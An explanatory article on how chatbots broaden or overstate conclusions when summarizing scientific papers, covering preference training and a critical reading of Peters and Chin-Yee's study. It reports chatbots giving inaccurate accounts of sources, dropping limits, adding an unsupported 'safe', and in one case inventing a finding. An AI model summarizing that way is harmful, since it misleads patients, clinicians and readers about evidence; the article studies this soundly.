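# Overgeneralized conclusions in language-model summaries of scientific research

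## How research claims are qualified and how chatbots learn to summarize

A research summary overgeneralizes when it states a conclusion that covers more people, times, conditions or actions than the conclusion in the source text, which may be an abstract, an article or a set of articles. Chatbots can summarize a paper in seconds. They run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) describe how a chatbot can overgeneralize by leaving out details that limit the scope of a conclusion, so that the summary makes a broader claim than the study supports.

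An invented trial shows how little it takes. Suppose its authors write:

> In 212 adults aged 60 to 75 with mildly high blood pressure, 20 mg of the drug once a day lowered blood pressure by 6 points more than a placebo did over 12 weeks, which suggests that the drug may help such patients in the short term.

And suppose a one-line summary reads:

> The drug lowers blood pressure in older adults.

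The problem with the summary is what it leaves out. Everything in it has some basis in the original, so a fact-checker looking for made-up content would find none.

A study's sample limits who its findings apply to. The trial included 212 people between 60 and 75 with mildly high blood pressure, so it gives no direct information about an 85-year-old, or about a 65-year-old with dangerously high pressure. Describing the participants as "older adults" makes the age range vague and omits the diagnosis. The sample size also matters because it helps a reader judge how much chance could have affected the result.

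The result applies only to the comparison and dose tested. Blood pressure may well have fallen in both groups, since people who join a trial sometimes change their habits, so the 6 points are only what the drug added to the placebo's result. The trial did not compare the drug with the pills that doctors already prescribe. Participants took 20 mg a day, and 5 mg might do nothing.

A trial's duration limits the period its conclusions cover. Many patients take blood pressure drugs for years, but a 12-week trial can't show whether the effect lasts or which side effects appear in the third year.

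Hedges are words, such as "suggests" and "may", that lower the confidence a writer expresses. Verb tense can also qualify a claim, because "lowered" describes what a drug did in one trial, while "lowers" describes what it does in general.

Every summary has to leave something out. A more careful summary would be "In a 12-week trial, the drug lowered blood pressure more than placebo in adults aged 60 to 75 with mild hypertension." This is thirteen words longer than the short version, and it still omits the dose, the size of the effect and the hedge. The person or program writing a summary has to choose which limits the reader can do without. Training largely determines which ones a chatbot leaves out.

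### Learning from text and from example answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts this text at more than 10 trillion tokens for the company's model Claude Opus 5.

A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages,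 gave Bush's name and dates in office and then stopped.

Pretraining already teaches a model something about summaries, because the web is full of them. On the forum site Reddit, for example, writers often end a long post with a summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used a collection of about 3 million such posts. One of its baselines used models with pretraining only, which were given several posts with good summaries, followed by a new post, and left to continue the pattern. So a model can pick up habits of summarizing before anyone has rated its answers. If the journalists and press officers whose work is in the pretraining text tend to drop the "12 weeks", a model could learn that too.

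Fine-tuning on example answers comes next. The prediction task stays the same, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to respond the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 13,000 prompts and answers that hired contractors wrote. Later recipes use many more examples and rely on other models to write them. Tülu 3 used roughly a million, according to Lambert, most of them machine-written. OpenAI's account of how it updates ChatGPT describes the company's own examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". A model can therefore pick up a habit in a second way. When an older model writes the example summaries, the new model learns to leave out the same things the older one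 tended to leave out.

### Learning from comparisons

In fine-tuning, the model learns to copy one answer, whereas in preference training it learns which of two whole answers is better. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and summarization was among the first language tasks on which researchers tried it.

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, showed hired raters pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post. The raters recorded which summary was better and how sure they were, producing 64,832 comparisons. Their written instructions listed six qualities in descending order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Accuracy meant giving the same information as the longer post, and concision meant being "short and to-the-point". A phrase like "over 12 weeks" can make a summary more accurate but less concise. The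 instructions gave no fixed rule for such trade-offs, which raters had to learn through practice and feedback. The target length was under 48 tokens, so the long sentence from the invented trial would probably not have fitted. The posts were about subjects like first dates and family quarrels, so raters would seldom have had to judge whether a summary should include details of a sample or a dose.

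Raters also disagree with each other. In this project, two raters who judged the same pair of summaries chose the same one 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The next step therefore requires a model of choice that allows for noise in the raters' judgments.

That step is to train a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number, or score, for an answer. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The standard assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the scores:

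$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r(B) - r(A))}$$

Let A be the eight-word summary of the drug trial and B the longer, more careful one, and say the reward model gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 1.0. Then r(B) − r(A) is −0.4, exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/1.67, or about 60%. Scores of 11.4 and 11.0 would give the same 60%, because only the gap counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. (The numbers are made up, and real raters might well lean towards B.)

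At first, the scores are little better than random. For each comparison in the data, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.51 if the rater chose A and 0.91 if the rater chose B. The procedure then adjusts the reward model's internal numbers slightly to lower the average penalty. If 60 raters in 100 choose A, the gap that gives the lowest average penalty is ln(60/40), again about 0.4. The method was still in use in 2025, when *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of reasoning models, gave the same formula for a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model.

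In this basic form, the data record which answer each rater preferred but not why. One rater may have picked A because it was shorter, another because it sounded surer, and a third because B had a clumsy clause in the middle, and all three choices raise r(A) in the same way. r(A) can rise even if no rater notices that A omits the "12 weeks". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy that developers fit to comparisons, not an absolute measure of quality.

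Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the chatbot from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the initial fine-tuned model. The weight of that penalty, usually written β, has a large effect on the result. If training reached its mathematical optimum, the odds of the chatbot writing A rather than B would grow by a factor of exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With a gap of 0.4 and the β of 0.05 that the team used in its main runs, that factor is exp(8), or roughly 3,000. Real training may not get near the optimum, but the arithmetic shows how a mild 60–40 lean among raters could become almost a fixed habit in the chatbot, whether they lean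 towards careful summaries or crisp ones.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the procedure from summaries to a general assistant, training a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Only 4.2% of the prompts from users asked for summaries, so the assistant learned what raters considered a good answer mostly from other tasks, such as writing a story or brainstorming ideas, where a missing qualification matters less.

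Developers have since changed nearly every part of this process. Some skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers. Language models now do much of the rating that people used to do. A model reads two answers, sometimes along with a written principle or checklist, and picks one. Cost is a major reason for the change. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, while model ratings are more consistent but more biased, so a model that favors a certain style is likely to do so repeatedly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company has also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

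Developers still use preference training, but now alongside other kinds of reinforcement learning, chiefly one that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics and code. Anthropic, for example, lists preference data among the training material for Claude Opus 5. Many developers no longer publish their full training methods, so outsiders often can't tell how much each stage shaped a given chatbot.

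After training, a chatbot's summaries also depend on a setting called temperature. The chatbot draws each token at random from candidates with different probabilities, and the temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the most likely ones. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so repeated requests give much the same summary. At higher values, it picks less likely tokens more often, so the summaries vary more.

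### The two questions

It is an empirical question how often chatbot summaries state a study's conclusion more broadly, firmly or prescriptively than the original paper does. The rate may depend on the model, the request and the kind of paper.

It is also unclear whether preference training causes the overgeneralization. It could do so if raters prefer answers that end on a decisive takeaway, the reward model learns to score such endings highly, and the chatbot then ends its research summaries the same way, omitting qualifications that were part of the result. But raters who have the source text may prefer the more careful version, or the reward model may learn something else from their choices. A chatbot that learned to summarize from press releases could also overstate findings without any influence from raters. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by comparing the same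 model's summaries of the same papers before and after preference training.

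## What counts as an overgeneralized conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee used three tests to tell a broader claim from a harmless rewording. They classed a conclusion as "generalized" if it was a generic, used the present tense, or recommended an action, and as "restricted" otherwise. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if it contained a generalized conclusion and its source text didn't.

### How a claim becomes broader

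A generic is a statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%". One abstract in the study reported that disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs". ChatGPT-4's summary stated that disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change", which extends the finding from the participants in some experiments to people in general.

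Changing one verb from the past to the present tense can turn the result of a single trial into a general claim. According to the paper on a caffeine trial, drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats per day than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, this became a statement that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

Other summaries turn a description into advice. Some researchers wrote that their findings had "immediate implications for government communicators", without naming anything the communicators should do. Claude 2's summary recommended that communicators consider more formal designs. Peters and Chin-Yee treat this as a broader claim because researchers may avoid making a recommendation when their evidence is too weak to support one. The boundary isn't always clear, though. They also count a summary in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote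 that the Mediterranean diet "should be considered", although the original authors had already come close to recommending it by writing that their results supported its use in heart patients.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not count shifts from association to causation. An association means only that two things tend to occur together, while a causal claim implies that changing one would change the other. *Narrative License*, a page by a University of Pennsylvania research group about language that goes beyond the evidence, gives the example of a sample of 80 undergraduates in which those who used social media more "reported slightly higher anxiety scores". The overstated version is that social media use "causes increased anxiety".

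Analyses of the Nurses' Health Study linked estrogen therapy after menopause to a lower risk of heart disease, but randomized trials later showed the opposite, with benefits only for younger women, as the news site Silicon Canals recounts. A summary that changed "linked to" into "protects against" would have misled patients even though the original data were genuine.

Wording can also imply causation to different degrees. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, three reviewers rated how strongly the phrases linking an exposure to an outcome implied causation in articles from 18 prominent journals. They saw no causal implication in 13.8% of cases, a weak one in 34.2% and a moderate one in 33.2%. A summary can therefore imply causation more strongly than the original paper without using the word "cause". In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples of a tense shift,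 the original paper reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had gestational diabetes, but ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk.

A summary can also turn a hedged claim into a certain one, which is another shift that Peters and Chin-Yee did not count. If a summary of the invented blood pressure trial read "The drug helps such patients in the short term", it would cover the same patients and the same period but omit the paper's "suggests" and "may".

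### Hedged but broad

A summary can change a conclusion's scope without changing its certainty, and vice versa. "The drug may help patients" keeps the hedge from the invented trial but omits the age range, the diagnosis and the time limit, so it covers far more people than the results support.

In a real trial of patients who had a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, those who took aspirin had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote in its summary that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. The word "suggests" makes this more tentative than the original paper's flat statement of the result, but the summary leaves out that the finding was limited to osteoarthritis patients and the first 90 days.

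Many of the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as overgeneralized contained hedges. They included these because the original researchers may not have had evidence for even a tentative version of the broader claim. The same problem occurs outside research summaries. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), an audit of how language models explain data from personal sensors, concludes that "may suggest stress" can overreach if nothing in the data points to stress.

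A researcher who counts only lost hedges will miss the enoxaparin sentence, and one who counts only lost limits will miss "The drug helps such patients in the short term".

### A worked example

Dulaglutide is a diabetes drug. Peters and Chin-Yee quote the conclusion of a trial in young people, along with a sentence from LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary, in which the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes. The patient group and the outcome are the same in both. Almost everything else has changed:

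| | Trial's conclusion | Model's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg | not mentioned |
| Schedule | once a week | not mentioned |
| Comparison | better than placebo | "effective", compared with nothing |
| Duration | through 26 weeks | not mentioned |
| Other treatment | with or without metformin or basal insulin | not mentioned |
| Body mass index | no effect | not mentioned |
| Tense | "was" | "is" |
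| Safety | not mentioned | "safe" |

Leaving out metformin and basal insulin hardly widens the claim, because the trial included patients who took one of them and patients who took neither. Leaving out the placebo and the 26 weeks is worse, for the same reasons as in the blood pressure trial. The result on body mass index also matters, because it shows a limit to the benefits that a family would want to know about if they hoped the drug would also reduce weight.

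The model added the word "safe." It may have overgeneralized from side-effect results elsewhere in the abstract, but if the abstract has none, the model made the claim up.

### Overgeneralization and invention

A chatbot can also invent a finding. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarize a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%.

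Illingworth and Jack ran poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester that supports people with mental health needs and one in Bristol that works with refugees and people seeking asylum. The participants wrote poems about environmental change, and the researchers analyzed the poems qualitatively to learn what the participants knew and thought about it. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in the paper.

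The dulaglutide sentence has an original in the source, but the 27% finding is invented. A reader checking the summary could expose the invented finding in seconds by searching for "27%" or "memory". A search for "dulaglutide" would lead to a real trial with a real benefit, so the reader would have to compare the summary's sentence with the original to see which limits are missing.

Illingworth writes that chatbots have more or less stopped giving him references that don't exist. He now runs into the "overclaim", in which the source is real but the summary goes further than it does, for example by reporting a correlation as a cause. This is one user's experience, and he noticed the 27% only because the paper was his own.

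### Faithful and warranted

Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether each summary was faithful (matched what its source text said), but not whether the summary or its source was warranted (supported by the evidence).

A summary can be warranted but unfaithful. Suppose five other trials, some of them several years long, had found the same benefit as the invented 12-week trial, in older adults of every age. "The drug lowers blood pressure in older adults" would then be reasonable to believe. It would still misreport the 12-week trial, because a reader would credit one small study with a conclusion that took six to establish.

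Sometimes the source itself overgeneralizes. If a paper based on a one-off survey says that social media causes anxiety, a summary that repeats the sentence is faithful to a claim that the survey can't support. Such papers are common. Silicon Canals reports on a study that found causal language in nearly half of a large set of social science papers whose data came from a single point in time.

A summary can also be unfaithful by being too narrow. If researchers make a well-supported general claim and a chatbot reduces it to a statement about one past sample, the reader learns less than they would from the source. Peters and Chin-Yee call this undergeneralization and found it far less often than overgeneralization.

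### Does the tense matter?

One of the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee list as overgeneralized is hard to object to. The original paper reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with less obesity-related cancer and fewer cancer deaths than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary keeps the same patients, comparison and outcomes, and mainly changes "was associated" to "is associated".

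Much of the count depends on shifts from past to present tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for four older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number with such a shift, for every model and every prompt. For example, both numbers are 41 out of 200 for GPT-4 Turbo with the simplest prompt. Many of these summaries probably also contained a new generic, since generics are in the present tense by definition. But anyone who considers tense a matter of style has reason to doubt some of the total.

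Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, tested whether a headline's wording affects how ordinary readers interpret the finding. They wrote two new versions of each of 18 real news headlines about health benefits. For example, "Plasma Therapy Helps Critically Ill Covid-19 Patients" also appeared with "Helped" and with "Helps Some" in place of "Helps". Each of 101 adults saw one version of every headline and rated how important the finding was and how likely it was to extend to people from diverse backgrounds. They also guessed the size of the study and estimated what percentage of the group in the headline would benefit.

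Changing "helps" to "helped" in the headline made no significant difference on any of the four measures. On average, readers estimated that 54.2% of the group would benefit when the headline was in the present tense and 55.0% when it was in the past tense. Adding "some" lowered the estimate to 50.0%. Clelland and Haigh conclude that writers who want readers to notice a limit have to state it outright.

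This weakens the case for treating a change in tense alone as a serious error in a summary for the public. But it does not show that "was" and "is" mean the same thing, and readers with more training may well respond to the difference.

### Do readers take generics as broader?

Generics are ambiguous. "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet" could be about some people, most people or everyone. If readers took "people" to mean "some people", a chatbot would do little harm by replacing a quantified claim with a generic.

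Clelland and Haigh describe earlier experiments by Cimpian and colleagues that suggest otherwise. People often accepted a statement about a fictional creature, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", as true when fewer than half of all lorches had purple feathers. But when they had only the statement, they inferred that over 90% did. A writer can therefore use a generic on modest evidence and leave readers with a much stronger belief. The headline experiment suggests that the effect is weaker with real treatments, since an estimate of 54% is well below "almost all".

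Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, compared laypeople, experts and chatbots. They took 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent journal articles, half in psychology and half in biomedicine, and wrote each one in three forms, as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Each participant saw six conclusions in each form and used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to do something with it, such as share it.

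The human participants were 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 experts with higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. The team also collected 50 sets of responses from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, through their public websites, with memory turned off and a new chat for every response.

Across all groups, people and chatbots rated generic conclusions as more widely applicable than past-tense conclusions (by 0.36 points on a five-point scale) and hedged conclusions (by 0.30 points). They rated past-tense conclusions as slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points) and hedged conclusions as less credible than generics (by 0.14 points).

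The groups differed in how they read the same generic. Compared with laypeople, their ratings were higher or lower by the following number of points:

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A psychologist who writes "people overestimate" something may mean a narrower claim than the public will take from it, and chatbots' ratings of how widely such claims apply are even further from psychologists' ratings than the public's are. Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, although each of those groups had only about 20 people. Changing a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople's. Peters and colleagues warn that telling authors to use the past tense may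 therefore do little to stop lay readers from overgeneralizing.

The survey ended by asking participants to choose the best way to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of those who chose, 64% picked "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% picked the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of 50 responses, and DeepSeek chose it in 2 of 50. One ChatGPT-5 response gave the reason that too much hedging "can dilute the message".

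These results are limited because participants saw single sentences without the surrounding article, and the team did not measure participants' prior knowledge of statins or lung cancer screening. Someone who rated a sentence as applying to "all people" may have believed it or only recognized how sweeping it sounded. The chatbots' ratings also don't show how they write summaries. The ratings are consistent with the idea that models use generics because they score generics as credible, but Peters and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

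### What a summary is for

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that chatbots change the wording of research findings but questions whether the changes are errors. He objects to using abstracts as the standard of comparison, because they are among the most cautious and compressed parts of a paper. In the discussion section, authors are expected to interpret their results, connect them with other work and explain why they matter. They often generalize more freely there than the chatbots did. Grawitch places a summary somewhere between the two, since readers want it to make sense of a finding, which takes some interpretation. In his view, Peters and Chin-Yee showed that chatbots depart from the text of abstracts, but had no way to separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

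He is right that their method can't make that separation, and the bariatric surgery example supports his point. But they also compared summaries of 100 full-length medical articles with the articles themselves, and the chatbots broadened conclusions there too, which the caution of abstracts can't explain.

Peters and Chin-Yee discussed the purpose of summaries in their paper, which came out before Grawitch's post. They accept that generalizing is a necessary part of science and that the public wants to know what a result means now, beyond the sample tested. But they argue that when a user asks only for a summary of a given text, any change in the scope of its claims is a fault in the output, even if the broader claim is true.

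That answer works well for a plain request, such as "Summarize this abstract". It works less well if the user asks what a study means for patients, because the user is then asking for an inference. But a chatbot can make an inference without attributing it to the researchers. One trial tested a procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries and no other surgical options, and its authors wrote that it "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary began "The study concluded that" and called the procedure "a safe and effective treatment option". The procedure may be effective, but a doctor who read the summary would be misled about what the researchers had concluded, whatever the doctor wanted the summary for.

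## How often chatbot summaries broaden a study's conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often chatbots broaden a conclusion by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. They registered their plan and coding rules in advance and published the results in *Royal Society Open Science* in April 2025.

### How the study worked

The source texts came from four general medical journals (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*) and four journals that covered science more widely (*Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*). Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each journal, working back from December 2023, for a total of 200. They also took 100 full articles on clinical studies from the medical journals. For each full article, they found the matching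 expert summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarizes new research for clinicians.

The researchers began with four models that many people were using in January 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's LLaMA 2 70B and Anthropic's Claude 2. In March 2025 they tested six newer models: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They used some models through the chat websites ordinary users see and others through an API, an interface for programmers that let them set the temperature. On the websites, they started a new chat for each summary so earlier summaries couldn't influence it.

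Of the 4,900 summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full articles. They cover only 300 source texts, because the models summarized the same texts, some of them several times with different prompts or settings. The six newer models summarized only the 100 medical abstracts, not the 100 from the wider science journals.

Two researchers then classified every source text and every summary as generalized or restricted. A text counted as generalized if it contained even one generic claim, present-tense result or recommendation. A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, recoded 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with the first two.

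Under this coding, if an abstract already contains even one generalized conclusion, no summary of it can count as overgeneralized, however much the summary adds. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 (54%) were generalized, 20 from the medical journals and 88 from the wider science journals. That left only 12 of the 100 science abstracts whose summaries could count as overgeneralized.

Almost all of the measured increase came from medicine. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked GPT-4 Turbo for a summary, 141 of its 200 summaries were generalized, 50 of medical abstracts and 91 of science abstracts. Among the original abstracts, 20 in medicine and 88 in science were generalized. LLaMA 2's summaries of the science abstracts were generalized slightly less often than the originals (83 against 88). Because so many science abstracts were already generalized, the coding had little room to detect an error in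 their summaries. The results therefore don't show that chatbots are safer with psychology papers than with drug trials.

### Two ways of counting

Peters and Chin-Yee counted overgeneralization in two ways. Their "overall" count is the number of generalized summaries minus the number of generalized source texts. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalized, and ChatGPT-4o produced 65 generalized summaries of them, so its overall count is 45.

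The "specific" count compares each summary with its own source text and includes only cases where a restricted text became a generalized summary. ChatGPT-4o did this 48 times and turned a generalized abstract into a restricted summary three times. The overall count of 45 is therefore the number of new overgeneralizations minus the number of reversals.

The same subtraction works for every other model and prompt in the paper's tables, with one small exception. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13, which should give −3, but the table gives 0. A net figure near zero can be mistaken for near-perfect fidelity because changes in opposite directions cancel out, and 23 of Claude 2's 200 summaries had changed category.

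The results below are for the 100 medical abstracts, using a prompt that simply asked for a summary. For this set, a breakdown into broadened and narrowed conclusions is available only for the newer models.

| Model | Generalized summaries | Overall (net) count | Broadened | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 14 | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 30 | | |
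| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | 31 | | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 45 | 48 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 21 | 26 | 5 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 69 | 71 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 26 | 29 | 3 |

The models differ so much that an average would fit almost none of them. Claude 2's summaries contained generalized conclusions about as often as the abstracts did, while LLaMA 3.3's nearly always did.

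The percentages in the paper are out of all 100 abstracts, but a model could broaden only the 80 that were restricted. Of those 80, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89%, ChatGPT-4o 60%, DeepSeek 36% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18%. These figures are all higher than the published ones, and they are more relevant to someone who gives a chatbot a carefully worded medical abstract.

In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. These are overall rates for the medical abstracts across three prompts. The lowest is for DeepSeek with the plain request, and the highest is for LLaMA 3.3 with a prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies. Utrecht University, Peters's institution, claimed in its press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. But the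 73% figure is for one model with one prompt, and the study tested whether conclusions were broader than the source, not whether they were false.

For the four older models, the paper also breaks the changes down by type, using all 200 abstracts. New generics were the most common. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic in 51 summaries, but only 41 of its summaries counted as overgeneralized. In at least ten cases, the abstract must already have had some other generalized conclusion, so the count of overgeneralized summaries misses the broadening that the new generic introduced.

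New recommendations were rare. Each of the four models added a recommendation to 3 to 6 of its 200 summaries and dropped one from 4 to 10, and each dropped more than it added. This is mildly reassuring, because unfounded medical advice is probably the most dangerous of the three changes. But there is no such breakdown for the newer models, and two of the paper's examples of new advice come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

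### What "39 times more likely" means

Peters and Chin-Yee analyzed their data with logistic regression, a statistical method for outcomes with two possible values, such as generalized or restricted. Its results are usually odds ratios, which are easy to misread.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For LLaMA 3.3's summaries of the medical abstracts, 89 were generalized and 11 were not, so the odds were 89/11, or about 8.1. For the abstracts, the odds were 20/80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is one divided by the other:

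$$\frac{89/11}{20/80} \approx 32$$

The paper's figure is 39 because the regression also adjusts for the prompt, the temperature and differences among the abstracts. Both 32 and 39 compare odds rather than frequencies. LLaMA 3.3's summaries were generalized about 4.5 times as often as the abstracts (89/20).

Peters and Chin-Yee nevertheless use their odds ratios to say how many times "more likely" the summaries were to contain generalized conclusions. Journalists repeated this wording. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) reported that summaries by older models were 2.6 times as likely as the abstracts to contain such conclusions, with figures of nine times for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times for LLaMA 3.3. The largest figure is impossible if taken literally. If 20% of the medical abstracts were generalized, a model would reach only five times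 that rate even if all its summaries were generalized.

The figure of 2.6 is also impossible. It comes mainly from the full set of 200 abstracts, 54% of which were generalized, and 2.6 times 54% is 140%. With the plain request through the API, 70.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were generalized, about 1.3 times the rate for the abstracts.

| Model | Odds ratio in the paper | Generalized summaries | Generalized abstracts | Times as often |
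|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (200 abstracts) | 2.6 | 70.5% | 54% | 1.3 |
| LLaMA 2 70B (200 abstracts) | 2.6 | 67% | 54% | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT-4o (medical abstracts) | 9 | 65% | 20% | 3.3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B (medical abstracts) | 39 | 89% | 20% | 4.5 |

Odds ratios are a standard way to compare groups, so none of this makes the regression wrong. They stay close to "times as often" when an event is rare, but generalized conclusions aren't rare, so here the two measures differ widely. The increase for LLaMA 3.3, from 20% to 89%, is still very large, and it would give readers good reason to worry even without the odds ratio of 39.

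Across all the models in the study, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. This pooled result is weighted heavily towards models that were already old when the study came out, because the six newer models account for only 1,400 of the summaries in the paper's tables of abstract results.

### Comparison with medical experts

People exaggerate research too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the chatbots with human writers. They had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize the 100 full medical articles and used the *NEJM Journal Watch* summaries of the same articles as the standard. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each article four times, once through the API and three times on the ChatGPT website. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized each article once, which brings the total to the 600 article summaries.

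The odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in the articles, and 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Utrecht University described the chatbots as "nearly five times as likely" as the experts to generalize broadly. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles (odds ratio 1.35).

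The percentages behind the 4.85 appear in the paper only as bars in a chart, without exact values. But it is possible to work out what an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean for different rates among the experts:

| If the experts generalized in | the chatbots would do so in | which is this many times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of summaries | 35% | 3.5 |
| 20% of summaries | 55% | 2.7 |
| 30% of summaries | 68% | 2.3 |
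| 40% of summaries | 76% | 1.9 |

If the experts generalized at close to the 20% rate in the medical abstracts, the chatbots generalized somewhat under three times as often as they did. "Nearly five times as likely" would be right only if the experts hardly ever generalized. The lower estimate may still be a little high, because an odds ratio that adjusts for differences among articles tends to be larger than one calculated from the raw percentages.

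The 4.85 is also an average of very different results. The newer models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, clearly differed significantly from the experts, with odds ratios of 17 and 29. For GPT-4 Turbo, the odds ratio was between 3.2 and 6.5 in three runs on the ChatGPT website and 2.1 through the API. The API result had a p-value of .017, which means a gap at least this large would occur 1.7% of the time if there were no real difference. Peters and Chin-Yee had set a threshold of .0125 to allow for the number of tests they ran, so by their own rule the API version did not differ significantly from the experts.

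DeepSeek's place in the ranking depends on the task. With the plain request, it broadened fewer medical abstracts than ChatGPT-4o did, but its odds ratio on the full articles was higher than ChatGPT-4o's. A full article gives a model more claims to choose from, including the looser ones in the discussion section. The full-article estimates for both models have wide margins of error, though, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

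Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The journalist overgeneralized the study's result, since the comparison with experts used 600 summaries and included no Llama models.

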